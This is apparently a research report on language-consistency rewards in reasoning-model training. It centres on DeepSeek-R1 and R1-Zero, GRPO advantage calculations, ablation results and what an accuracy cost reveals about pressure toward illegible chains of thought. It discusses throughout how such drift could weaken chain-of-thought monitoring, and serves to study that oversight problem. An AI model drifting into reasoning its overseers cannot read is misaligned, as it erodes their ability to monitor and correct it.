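# Language-consistency rewards and what their accuracy cost says about drift in reasoning models

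## Why reasoning models drift from readable language, and how DeepSeek-R1 was kept readable

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering. This text, called the chain of thought, often reads like a person talking through a problem, setting up an equation, trying a method, finding a mistake and starting again. Developers build such models mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely in future. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the chain of thought can move away from language that people can read, which researchers call drift.

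*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, and its chains of thought mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from readable examples, and during training it received a language-consistency reward, an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek-AI reported that this reward made the model slightly less accurate. The small loss raises the question of whether reasoning models in general have only a weak incentive to abandon readable language.

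Drift from readable language matters to people who hope to oversee AI systems by reading what they write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that an automated monitor can read a model's chain of thought, flag signs of intended misbehaviour, and block the response or pass it to a person. It also warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile, because more reinforcement learning on final answers might remove the incentive to write legibly.

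### What a reward for correct answers leaves free

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final answer and ignores how the reasoning reads. DeepSeek ran it with an algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current model samples a group of outputs, each with its own chain of thought and answer; DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1-Zero. Every output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each output with the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

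$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of outputs with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. A clipping rule limits the benefit of changing these probabilities a lot in any one update.

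Under outcome supervision, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an output. If one of the four correct outputs switched into Chinese halfway through, all its tokens get +1.73, whether they are English or Chinese, and even if they belong to wrong steps or filler. The wording of the reasoning therefore affects the reward only through its effect on the answer. If switching languages makes a correct answer more likely, outputs that switch will appear more often among the rewarded ones, and training will make switching more common. If switching has no effect on the answer, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

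Developers can grade the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a separate reward model scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. DeepSeek tried such graders while developing R1 but abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, and they expected the model to learn to exploit any learned grader.

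Two things still limit drift in wording. Korbak and colleagues point out that before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns from human text a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. The GRPO objective also includes a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler term, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, explains that a model can diverge far from its reference over thousands of steps, and that DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model during long runs. The penalty then slows movement between replacements but doesn't limit the total distance the model can move.

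### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the effects of outcome-based training with few other influences. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text, and applied GRPO without first training it on worked examples. The model earned two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, while programming solutions were checked against test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags before the answer. The prompt contained instructions to reason and then answer, but no advice on how to reason, because the developers wanted to see what the model would do on its own. Neither the rewards nor the prompt specified a language.

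The training optimised for accuracy, and accuracy rose sharply. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for secondary-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of DeepSeek-AI's report, or to 77.9% according to the revised version. Meanwhile, its chains of thought lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try alternatives.

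They were also hard to read. The model mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its responses often lacked the formatting that would help a user find the answer. It gave only the final result where a reader would expect a summary of the solution. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek writes that the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English, "might be the cause" of the mixing when no language-consistency reward is present. The questions in the reinforcement-learning set were also all in Chinese or English. This plausibly explains why the model's second language was Chinese and not, say, Finnish, but it explains less about why the model switched in the middle of an argument. The reward did not discourage switching, since a correct answer earned the same whether the reasoning was in one language or two.

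The French company Mistral saw the same behaviour with a different base model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments without language constraints, outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

### The training of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages, all of which addressed readability: fine-tuning on readable examples, reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward, a larger round of fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

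DeepSeek calls the readable examples, which numbered only in the thousands, cold-start data because they give the model a starting point before reinforcement learning. It says its motive was mainly product-driven, because users find a response more engaging when the reasoning resembles a person's first-person thought. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and stresses that the style results from its own engineering.

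Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero. The team collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero produce several solutions to each, using a fairly high sampling temperature of 1.0 to make the outputs more diverse. They kept readable solutions with correct answers, using software to compare mathematical expressions and rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style. The team then prompted a language model with these before-and-after examples to rewrite more traces, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, refined the reasoning and wrote the summaries that R1-Zero had left out. To prevent language mixing, the team instructed DeepSeek-V3 to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

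If DeepSeek-V3 can translate a mixed-language trace from R1-Zero, then a solution found in two languages can be written in one. This does not show that R1-Zero could have found the solution using only one language, because it had already solved the problem before the translation. The developers were unsure how much they lost by editing the traces, and acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond the limits of human ideas about how to reason. But they also reported better performance from the reasoning pattern they had designed than from R1-Zero, so at this stage readability and accuracy did not obviously conflict.

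After fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on the cold-start data, DeepSeek applied the same large-scale reinforcement learning as before, on mathematics, programming, science and logic. Language mixing came back. The developers saw it often, particularly when the training prompts were in several languages, which means that a few thousand clean examples had not been enough to prevent it. They responded with the language-consistency reward:

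$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 900 words in the target language scores 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the task reward to form the final reward.

The rewards are simply added, so, leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer contributes 1 and perfect language consistency contributes another 1. A correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language therefore scores 1.5, while a wrong answer entirely in English scores 1. A model cannot raise its score by giving up a correct answer to improve its language consistency. At best it can tie, if every word of the correct output was in the wrong language.

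The language reward has the strongest effect on problems the model already solves reliably. If all 16 outputs in a group are correct, their accuracy rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and a reward for correctness alone provides no training signal. Suppose the language reward is added, and 15 outputs are entirely in the target language while one is at 90%. The rewards differ by only 0.1, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is now tiny. The inconsistent output gets an advantage of about −3.9, and the others get about +0.26 each. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the standard deviation is much larger, so the same lapse has little effect on the advantages.

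*Magistral* describes a variant of the language-consistency reward that gave a flat bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found the same language throughout, and nothing for partial consistency. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages so that the model would reason in the user's language.

Both rewards measure which language the words belong to, not whether a human can follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls the second property legibility. An English chain of thought full of private abbreviations or broken sentences could earn DeepSeek's full language reward, as long as the counter accepted its words as English.

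DeepSeek continued this reinforcement learning until performance on reasoning tasks levelled off, then used the resulting model to write training data. The team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. They still found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" despite the language-consistency reward, so they also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The team added roughly 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned on all of it for two passes.

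Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that this second round of fine-tuning started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from the weights altered by the first round of reinforcement learning. Only the text carried over, after filters had removed the mixed-language chains. If the earlier training had given the model a tendency to drift that rarely showed in its correct and tidy outputs, little of it would have reached the new model this way.

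The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, on a wider range of prompts. Rules again determined the reward for mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The revised version of DeepSeek-AI's report also includes the language-consistency reward in this stage. The developers scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but they scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the chain of thought. A learned reward model therefore put direct pressure on the reasoning text, but to make it harmless rather than readable.

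R1's pipeline involved so much selection and rewriting that the finished model is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Marjanović and colleagues make this point about R1's human-like style of reasoning, which may owe a great deal to the curated data and fine-tuning, and it applies equally to R1's consistent language. R1-Zero is better evidence of how a model writes when only its answers are rewarded. The "slight" loss of accuracy that DeepSeek reported concerns the language-consistency reward alone, without the rewritten examples or the filters.

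## What an accuracy cost can reveal about an incentive

If a reasoning model could gain a lot of accuracy by leaving readable language, rewarding it for staying in one language should lower its accuracy a lot. DeepSeek's reward lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests there was little to gain. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) applies similar reasoning to explanations of drift. If a model's language drifts at random, penalizing strange language shouldn't hurt performance. 1a3orn understands that such penalties do hurt it, and concludes that random drift is probably not the whole explanation.

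Drift pressure is the extent to which moving away from readable language raises the reward that training maximises. An accuracy cost is indirect evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on the weight of the language reward, what the training algorithm does with that reward, and what the experiment measures. Simple algebra makes these dependencies exact. The bounds, break-even rule and worked examples below are original to this report, not results from the papers cited alongside them.

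### How much accuracy a language reward can cost

Let $A$ be a model's expected accuracy on its training problems and $L$ its expected language consistency, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Let $w$ be the weight of the language reward. DeepSeek reported adding the language score directly to the task reward. Taken literally, this means $w = 1$.

Now imagine an ideal optimiser, which always finds the best model within reach. If the reward is accuracy alone, it finds a model with accuracy $A_0$ and consistency $L_0$. If the reward is $A + wL$, it finds a model with accuracy $A_w$ and consistency $L_w$. The accuracy-only model was also within reach, so its total cannot be higher:

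$$A_w + wL_w \ge A_0 + wL_0$$

Moving the terms around gives a limit on the accuracy cost:

$$A_0 - A_w \le w\,(L_w - L_0)$$

An ideal optimiser's loss in accuracy is therefore at most $w$ times its gain in consistency. If $w = 1$ and consistency rises from 0.8 to 1.0, accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points. A loss of one or two points would then be informative, because the reward was strong enough to force a much larger one. But if the unconstrained model's consistency was already 0.98, the loss could be at most 2 points however useful the foreign words were, because the optimiser would keep any that were worth more than the reward for removing them. A small loss is therefore little evidence that the foreign words were unhelpful if consistency hardly changed.

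A small weight has the same effect. Mistral's flat bonus of 0.1 for a response in one language corresponds to $w = 0.1$, and $L$ is the share of responses that earn it. If that share rose from zero to 100%, an ideal optimiser would lose at most 10 points of accuracy. If half the responses had earned the bonus anyway, the limit would be 5. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes Mistral's loss as minimal, but a bonus of this size could not have caused a very large loss in an ideal optimiser.

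A similar argument shows what the measured cost leaves out. Let $A_R$ be the highest accuracy of any model that stays entirely in the target language. The optimiser could have chosen that model but didn't, so $A_w + wL_w \ge A_R + w$, and therefore:

$$A_0 - A_R \ge (A_0 - A_w) + w\,(1 - L_w)$$

Perfect consistency would lower accuracy by at least the measured drop plus $w$ times the remaining inconsistency. If a model loses 1 point of accuracy and its consistency settles at 0.97 with $w = 1$, perfect consistency would lower accuracy by at least 4 points in total. This bound holds only for the ideal optimiser. A real model writes some stray words by accident, and the formula would count these as useful.

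### When a foreign word pays for itself

The same trade-off applies to a single chain of thought. If a share $m$ of its words are off-target, it earns a language reward of $w(1-m)$ instead of $w$. Its expected total reward is higher only if the off-target words raise the chance of a correct answer by more than $wm$.

With $m = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, the break-even point is 10 percentage points. Few changes of wording are likely to raise accuracy that much, so a reward of this size should remove most long passages in another language. One foreign word in 2,000, however, lowers the reward by only 0.0005, so an ideal optimiser keeps it if it raises accuracy by more than a twentieth of a percentage point, for example by helping the model recall the right theorem.

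The penalty for each word outside the target language also shrinks as the chain of thought gets longer. A 20-word aside in Chinese lowers the reward by 0.02 in a chain of 1,000 words and by 0.002 in a chain of 10,000. R1-Zero's chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, so a reward based on the share of target-language words penalizes each switch less and less over that period.

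In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi quotes measurements by the evaluation company Apollo Research, which found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. If these were shares of words and $w$ were 1, the penalty would be about half a percentage point for GPT-5.3-Codex and almost nothing for GPT-5. A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's would therefore put little pressure on either model.

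The break-even rule affects how to interpret an ablation, which compares training with and without the reward. The model trained with the reward can keep the rare switches that help most and give up the long passages that help least. The difference in accuracy then shows how much the abandoned passages helped accuracy, not how much accuracy the model would lose if it had to give up every foreign word.

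### What GRPO does with the combined reward

DeepSeek's optimiser, GRPO, was not ideal because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the effective penalty for a foreign word changes from one group to the next.

Take a group of four outputs to one question. Two are correct and two are wrong, and in each pair one output has a consistency of 1.0 and the other 0.9. With $w = 1$ the mean reward is 1.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, which gives these advantages:

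| Output | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, consistency 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.09 |
| Correct, consistency 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, consistency 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, consistency 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.09 |

A correct answer adds about 2.0 to an output's advantage and staying in the target language adds about 0.2, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the raw rewards. Training still reinforces the correct output that switched languages, only slightly less than the correct output that did not.

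If all four outputs are correct, only the language reward separates them. With two at each level of consistency, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and the consistent outputs get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The same lapse now lowers an output's advantage by 2.0, ten times as much as before. The advantages would be the same if all four outputs were wrong.

The weight $w$ has no influence in such a group, because it cancels:

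$$\frac{w L_i - w\,\text{mean}(L)}{w\,\text{std}(L)} = \frac{L_i - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}$$

Cutting $w$ from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the effect of the lapse from 0.2 to 0.02 in the mixed group but leave it at 2.0 in the all-correct group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves the corresponding result for groups in which every attempt fails and tests it on language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried three weights for this reward, spanning a tenfold range. The advantages peaked at similar sizes each time, and in every run the agents ended up predicting well but completing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents without the extra reward. A language reward is unlikely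 to be as destructive, because a model can write in English and still solve a problem, whereas an agent can make prediction easier by doing nothing useful. In both cases, though, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's weight. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives a related effect for models that are allowed to decline to answer, in which raising the penalty for errors beyond a certain point no longer changes how fast training moves.

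The weight cancels more often when the problems are easier. With 16 outputs per question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all 16 right about 19% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 85%. As the model gets better at its training problems, more of the remaining signal comes from the language reward. If it then carries the habit of staying in one language over to harder problems, it may avoid switching even where the gain in accuracy would have outweighed the lost language reward.

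Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* another way that GRPO can depart from the ideal. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easier one, whatever weights the developer assigns. One remedy they tested was to give the easier reward only when the harder one had reached a threshold. For DeepSeek, this would have meant rewarding consistent language only in correct answers. Language consistency is probably the easier of DeepSeek's two rewards, since a model that has learned from readable examples can write in English long before it can solve a competition problem. GRPO could therefore lose more accuracy than the ideal bound allows, and the measured loss could overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to write readably.

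### Gain, push and distance

"The incentive to drift" can mean the total accuracy a model could gain by drifting, how strongly each training step favors drift, or how far the text eventually drifts. An ablation with a language reward comes closest to measuring the total gain, $A_0 - A_R$. The other two can be large even when this gain is small, and vice versa.

The push depends on how often the model already uses the drifted wording. Suppose that at some point in its reasoning a model picks an unreadable phrasing with probability $p$ and a readable one otherwise, and that the unreadable phrasing raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. If an adjustable score $\theta$ sets the probability in the usual way, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then the expected accuracy changes with the score at the rate

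$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

A phrasing that would add 20 points of accuracy but appears once in a thousand attempts gets a push of about 0.0002. One that would add only 2 points but appears half the time gets 0.005, or 25 times as much. A valuable phrasing can therefore stay rare for a long time while a trivial one spreads quickly. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) plots the same $p(1-p)$ factor and finds that solutions that have become very rare receive almost no training signal and cannot recover.

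The distance is harder to connect with accuracy because of neutral drift, which neither raises nor lowers the reward. Suppose that in another group of four outputs, two are correct and two contain Chinese, and the Chinese has no effect on the answers. The chance that the two correct outputs are the two with Chinese is one in six. If they are, and only accuracy is rewarded, every token in those outputs gets an advantage of +1, every token in the others gets −1, and training makes Chinese more common. The reverse coincidence is equally likely, so the average push is zero. But training applies one update after another, and the model draws each group from the probabilities left by the last update, so the individual pushes need not cancel out.

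*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes this process with an equation of the Wright–Fisher type, which population geneticists use for random changes in gene frequency. Let $p_i$ be the probability of solution $i$ and $B$ the batch size. For a single solution, the equation reduces to:

$$dp_i = F_i\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{B}}\;dW$$

The term $F_i$ is the systematic force on the solution, and the term with $dW$ is random noise. Under GRPO, no systematic force favours one correct solution over another, so noise moves the model among them until it settles on one or a few. The noise disappears once a probability reaches 0 or 1, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is then zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) attributes similar noise to the limited number of outputs per group and shows that its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so going from 16 outputs to 64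 would halve it. In a small simulation with three equally correct tokens, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* found that GRPO settled on a single token even when all three started with the same probability.

The equation also implies that, without a systematic force, the expected value of $p_i$ stays where it started. An unreadable phrasing that begins at 2% would eventually take over in about 2% of runs. This simple form of neutral drift gives unreadable phrasings no advantage on average, although any particular run may adopt some of them. A real model uses the same weights for many word choices, so a chance success in one place can change its style in many others.

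1a3orn describes a related mechanism, borrowing the word "spandrel" from evolutionary biology for a by-product with no function. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning and then gets the answer right, training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition. The repetition then recurs when the model reasons this way again. Training does favor the odd text in this case, but only because it appears alongside good reasoning, so removing it would lower accuracy little or not at all.

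A model may therefore drift a long way with no gain in accuracy. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports training runs in which nonsense tokens multiplied while accuracy held steady or rose. A language reward could remove this kind of drift, raising $L$ while leaving $A$ unchanged. Conversely, a model that uses one very helpful foreign word per 2,000 has hardly drifted, yet it might lose a good deal of accuracy without that word.

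Researchers disagree about how much a model's language can drift when drifting brings no gain. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one participant argues that commercial incentives and good training procedures will both work against strange reasoning as long as it is less efficient than English. Others reply that the meanings of words can shift because nothing rewards a model for keeping them fixed. A small accuracy cost is consistent with both accounts. It suggests that whatever language a model drifts into is not far more effective than English, but it can't show that a model will stay in English without a reward for doing so.

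Deleting the strange text from a finished chain of thought does not measure how much accuracy a model gains by writing that way instead of readably. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning. Yet across many responses to the same questions, there was no real correlation between illegibility and performance. A model can depend on the words it has written even if readable words would have worked equally well. Deletion tests that dependence, whereas training with a language reward gives the model a chance to learn to reason in readable words instead.

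### When a small cost indicates weak pressure

Even a well-measured accuracy cost can mislead if the unconstrained model never found the forms of drift that would have helped it. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. A useful private notation that the starting model would write once in 100 million outputs would probably never have appeared, and GRPO can only reinforce what appears in an output. The unconstrained accuracy $A_0$ would then be lower than it could have been, and the estimated cost would be too small. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* provides modest evidence that ordinary training misses useful alternatives. Its method makes the model sample reasoning in several languages during training. Adding this method to GSPO, a variant of GRPO, raised average accuracy on a multilingual set of school mathematics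 problems by 6.6% over plain GSPO and left it 1.3% above ordinary GRPO. An estimate that is too low for this reason still describes the incentive in the run that produced it, but is unreliable as a forecast for training that explores more widely.

Both runs must also last long enough. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A comparison that stopped before such a change would miss any advantage of drift that appears only in very long reasoning. The direction of drift may also change during training. A comment on 1a3orn's post quotes Meta's report on CWM, a code-generation model, which says that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes less common early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when training reinforces some successful outputs that contain it.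 If useful drift takes time to develop, a short experiment will underestimate how much accuracy the language reward sacrifices. It will overestimate the loss if the reward merely slows learning and the constrained model would have caught up with more training.

The reward also has to measure legibility, but DeepSeek's measures only the share of words in the target language. If a model gained accuracy from English that people cannot follow, it could keep that gain under the reward, so the comparison would understate the accuracy cost of legible reasoning. A crude word counter could instead overstate it. If the counter treated variable names or quoted foreign terms as words in the wrong language, the model would lose reward for readable text, and some of the measured accuracy cost would come from those errors.

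Finally, the benchmark must be hard enough to show a difference. If a readable model already scores 95%, an unreadable one can beat it by at most 5 points, even if it reasons much better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. A test made up mostly of easier problems would therefore understate the accuracy cost. It would also leave out the problems on which models have the most trouble keeping to one language, since *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models' language consistency fell further as tasks got harder.

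Very hard tests can hide a difference too, because two models that solve almost nothing will have almost the same score. A test with too few questions can also hide one. Suppose two models each answer 500 questions once and both have a true accuracy near 90%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The experimenters could not reliably distinguish a real loss of 2 or 3 points from chance. Sampling several answers per question and comparing the models question by question would reduce this error, but only repeated training runs would show how much the result varies from run to run.

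## DeepSeek's own measurements

DeepSeek-AI reported the small drop in accuracy months before it published the evidence. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, mentions "ablation experiments" in which the language-consistency reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but gives no scores and doesn't describe the model. The sentence appears in the account of R1's training, so a reader could easily assume it refers to R1. The experiment was published in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and used a model about a hundredth of R1's size. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to peer reviewers' comments, which may be why the experiment was published.

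### Training with and without the language reward

DeepSeek ran the ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it had made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen series on text from the R1 pipeline. It trained this model with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language-consistency reward and once without. Language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two runs had comparable scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, but the model trained with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. In the published experiment, the "slight degradation" mentioned in the January report was therefore a loss in coding performance.

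DeepSeek published these results as curves, not a table of scores, and its description doesn't mention error bars, repeated runs or the reward weight. The axes still limit how large the effects could be. The consistency axis has labels from 0.86 to 1.00, so the two runs differed by roughly 14 points at most. The LiveCodeBench axis has labels from 38% to 50%, which covers both the improvement during training and the gap between the runs, so the gap, which DeepSeek calls slight, is probably no more than a few points.

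What we can infer from this small loss depends on the missing weight. If DeepSeek added the reward at full strength, as it did for R1, an ideal optimiser would have given up as much as 14 points of accuracy on its training problems to gain 14 points of consistency. The loss on LiveCodeBench was much smaller, which suggests that the foreign words the reward removed added little to the model's accuracy. At a weight of 0.1, the same optimiser would have given up at most 1.4 points, so the loss would have been small however useful the foreign words were.

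Chance could also explain some of the result. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each when it tracked R1-Zero's accuracy during training. If it did the same here, random variation in the answers gives each point on the curve a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points. Comparing whole curves averages out much of this noise, so a steady gap of five points would be visible, but a gap of one point might not be. Averaging does not remove random differences between training runs. If DeepSeek trained one model with the reward and one without, as its description suggests, the small difference in coding might have appeared between two runs with identical rewards.

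Even if the coding loss is real, it may not mean that the model needed a second language. Reasoning about a program includes many keywords, variable names and fragments of code. DeepSeek defined its reward as the share of words in the target language, with no stated exception for code. If the word counter classed these items as English, they would lower the language score of a chain of thought in Chinese, and the model could raise its reward by quoting less code. Some of the loss would then come from discouraging code rather than language mixing. This would also fit the absence of a clear loss in mathematics, where much of the working is in symbols that belong to no language.

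The average consistency score also doesn't distinguish mixing languages within a chain of thought from writing the whole chain in the wrong language. A score of 0.86 could mean that one word in seven is foreign in every chain, or that 14% of the chains are entirely in the wrong language and the rest are perfectly consistent. DeepSeek's training questions were in Chinese or English. A model that reasoned entirely in English about a Chinese question would score zero for consistency on it, although anyone who reads English could follow the reasoning. AIME is in English, so if most of the inconsistency came from Chinese questions, removing it would hardly change the AIME score, even if reasoning in English had helped a good deal on the Chinese ones.

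### What a small, already readable model leaves open

The ablation isolates the effect of the language reward far better than comparing R1-Zero with R1 does, because its two runs began from the same model. But DeepSeek had already trained that model on readable text. According to the supplement, this text was the cold-start data used for R1, which would mean thousands of examples. Elsewhere, *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained the distilled models on the 800,000 samples from R1's later fine-tuning stage, after removing mixed-language reasoning. The graphs do not show which description is right. The LiveCodeBench axis begins near the released 7B distilled model's score of 37.6%, as expected if the runs started from that model, but the AIME axis begins about ten points below its score of 55.5%.

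On either description, the run without the reward started close to ordinary Chinese and English. A model just trained on readable examples will seldom write anything very different from them, so GRPO has little else to reinforce. The ablation therefore estimates how much accuracy such a model gains from the drift that develops in 5,000 steps. R1-Zero started with no readable examples and trained for about twice as many steps. Language consistency in the ablation fell during training, so a longer run might have widened the gap in consistency, and perhaps in accuracy.

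The accuracy cost could be smaller or larger in a bigger model. Such a model may have learned both languages well enough to lose nothing by keeping to one, but it may also be better at finding a compressed or private style that improves its accuracy. An experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model and one reward setting can't distinguish these possibilities, and DeepSeek did not publish the same comparison for the 671-billion-parameter model.

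In the simple model of neutral drift, the expected share of off-target words stays at its starting value. If that value was 2%, chance alone would raise the share to 14% or higher in at most one run in seven. Such drift could therefore have produced the steady fall in consistency, but a more likely cause is a systematic push towards mixing, either because mixing helped the model or because it appeared alongside reasoning that did.

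*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a parallel case in a smaller relative of the same model, using successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1. Other researchers had made Tina-Open-RS1 by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On English problems from a held-out mathematics test, language mixing rose from 25% to 100% over the checkpoints. Responses that switched languages earned higher average rewards than single-language responses to the same question, so GRPO reinforced them.

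This result is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that its 7B model lost no noticeable mathematical accuracy when the reward suppressed mixing, even though it looks like evidence that mixing improves mathematical reasoning. Comparing responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for the approach each response takes. If the model tends to switch languages when it is following a promising method, the responses that switch will score higher even if switching contributes nothing. Training with a language reward lets the model keep the method and write it in one language. Because responses that switch score higher, GRPO still tends to make mixing more common, so the pressure towards drift in this model was real even if little accuracy depended on mixing.

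### Scores at each stage of R1's training

The *Nature* version of the R1 paper adds a table of scores for R1-Zero, R1 and three intermediate models. Dev1 is the base model after fine-tuning on the cold-start data. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward. Dev3 is the base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples instead, and R1 is Dev3 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating for competitive programmers. CNMO is a Chinese national mathematics competition for secondary schools, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

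| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The language reward did not cause the large drop in accuracy between R1-Zero and Dev1, because DeepSeek had not yet introduced it. DeepSeek added the reward in the next stage, which started from Dev1 and produced Dev2. During that stage, AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, CNMO from 58.0% to 73.9%, and every other score in the table rose too. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of study notes on the paper, speculates that the reward may have weakened the model's reasoning, because R1-Zero scored higher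 on AIME than Dev2. That comparison also includes the drop that came before the reward. Accuracy might have risen further without the reward, but the table has no such run to compare.

DeepSeek attributes that drop to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The word "drop" is a little misleading, because Dev1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had received no reinforcement learning, rather than from R1-Zero. It had to learn from a few thousand examples everything that R1-Zero had learned in 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy was 15.6% at the start of its training, so 59.0% after so few examples is a large gain. Dev1 evidently learned a good deal of R1-Zero's skill from readable text.

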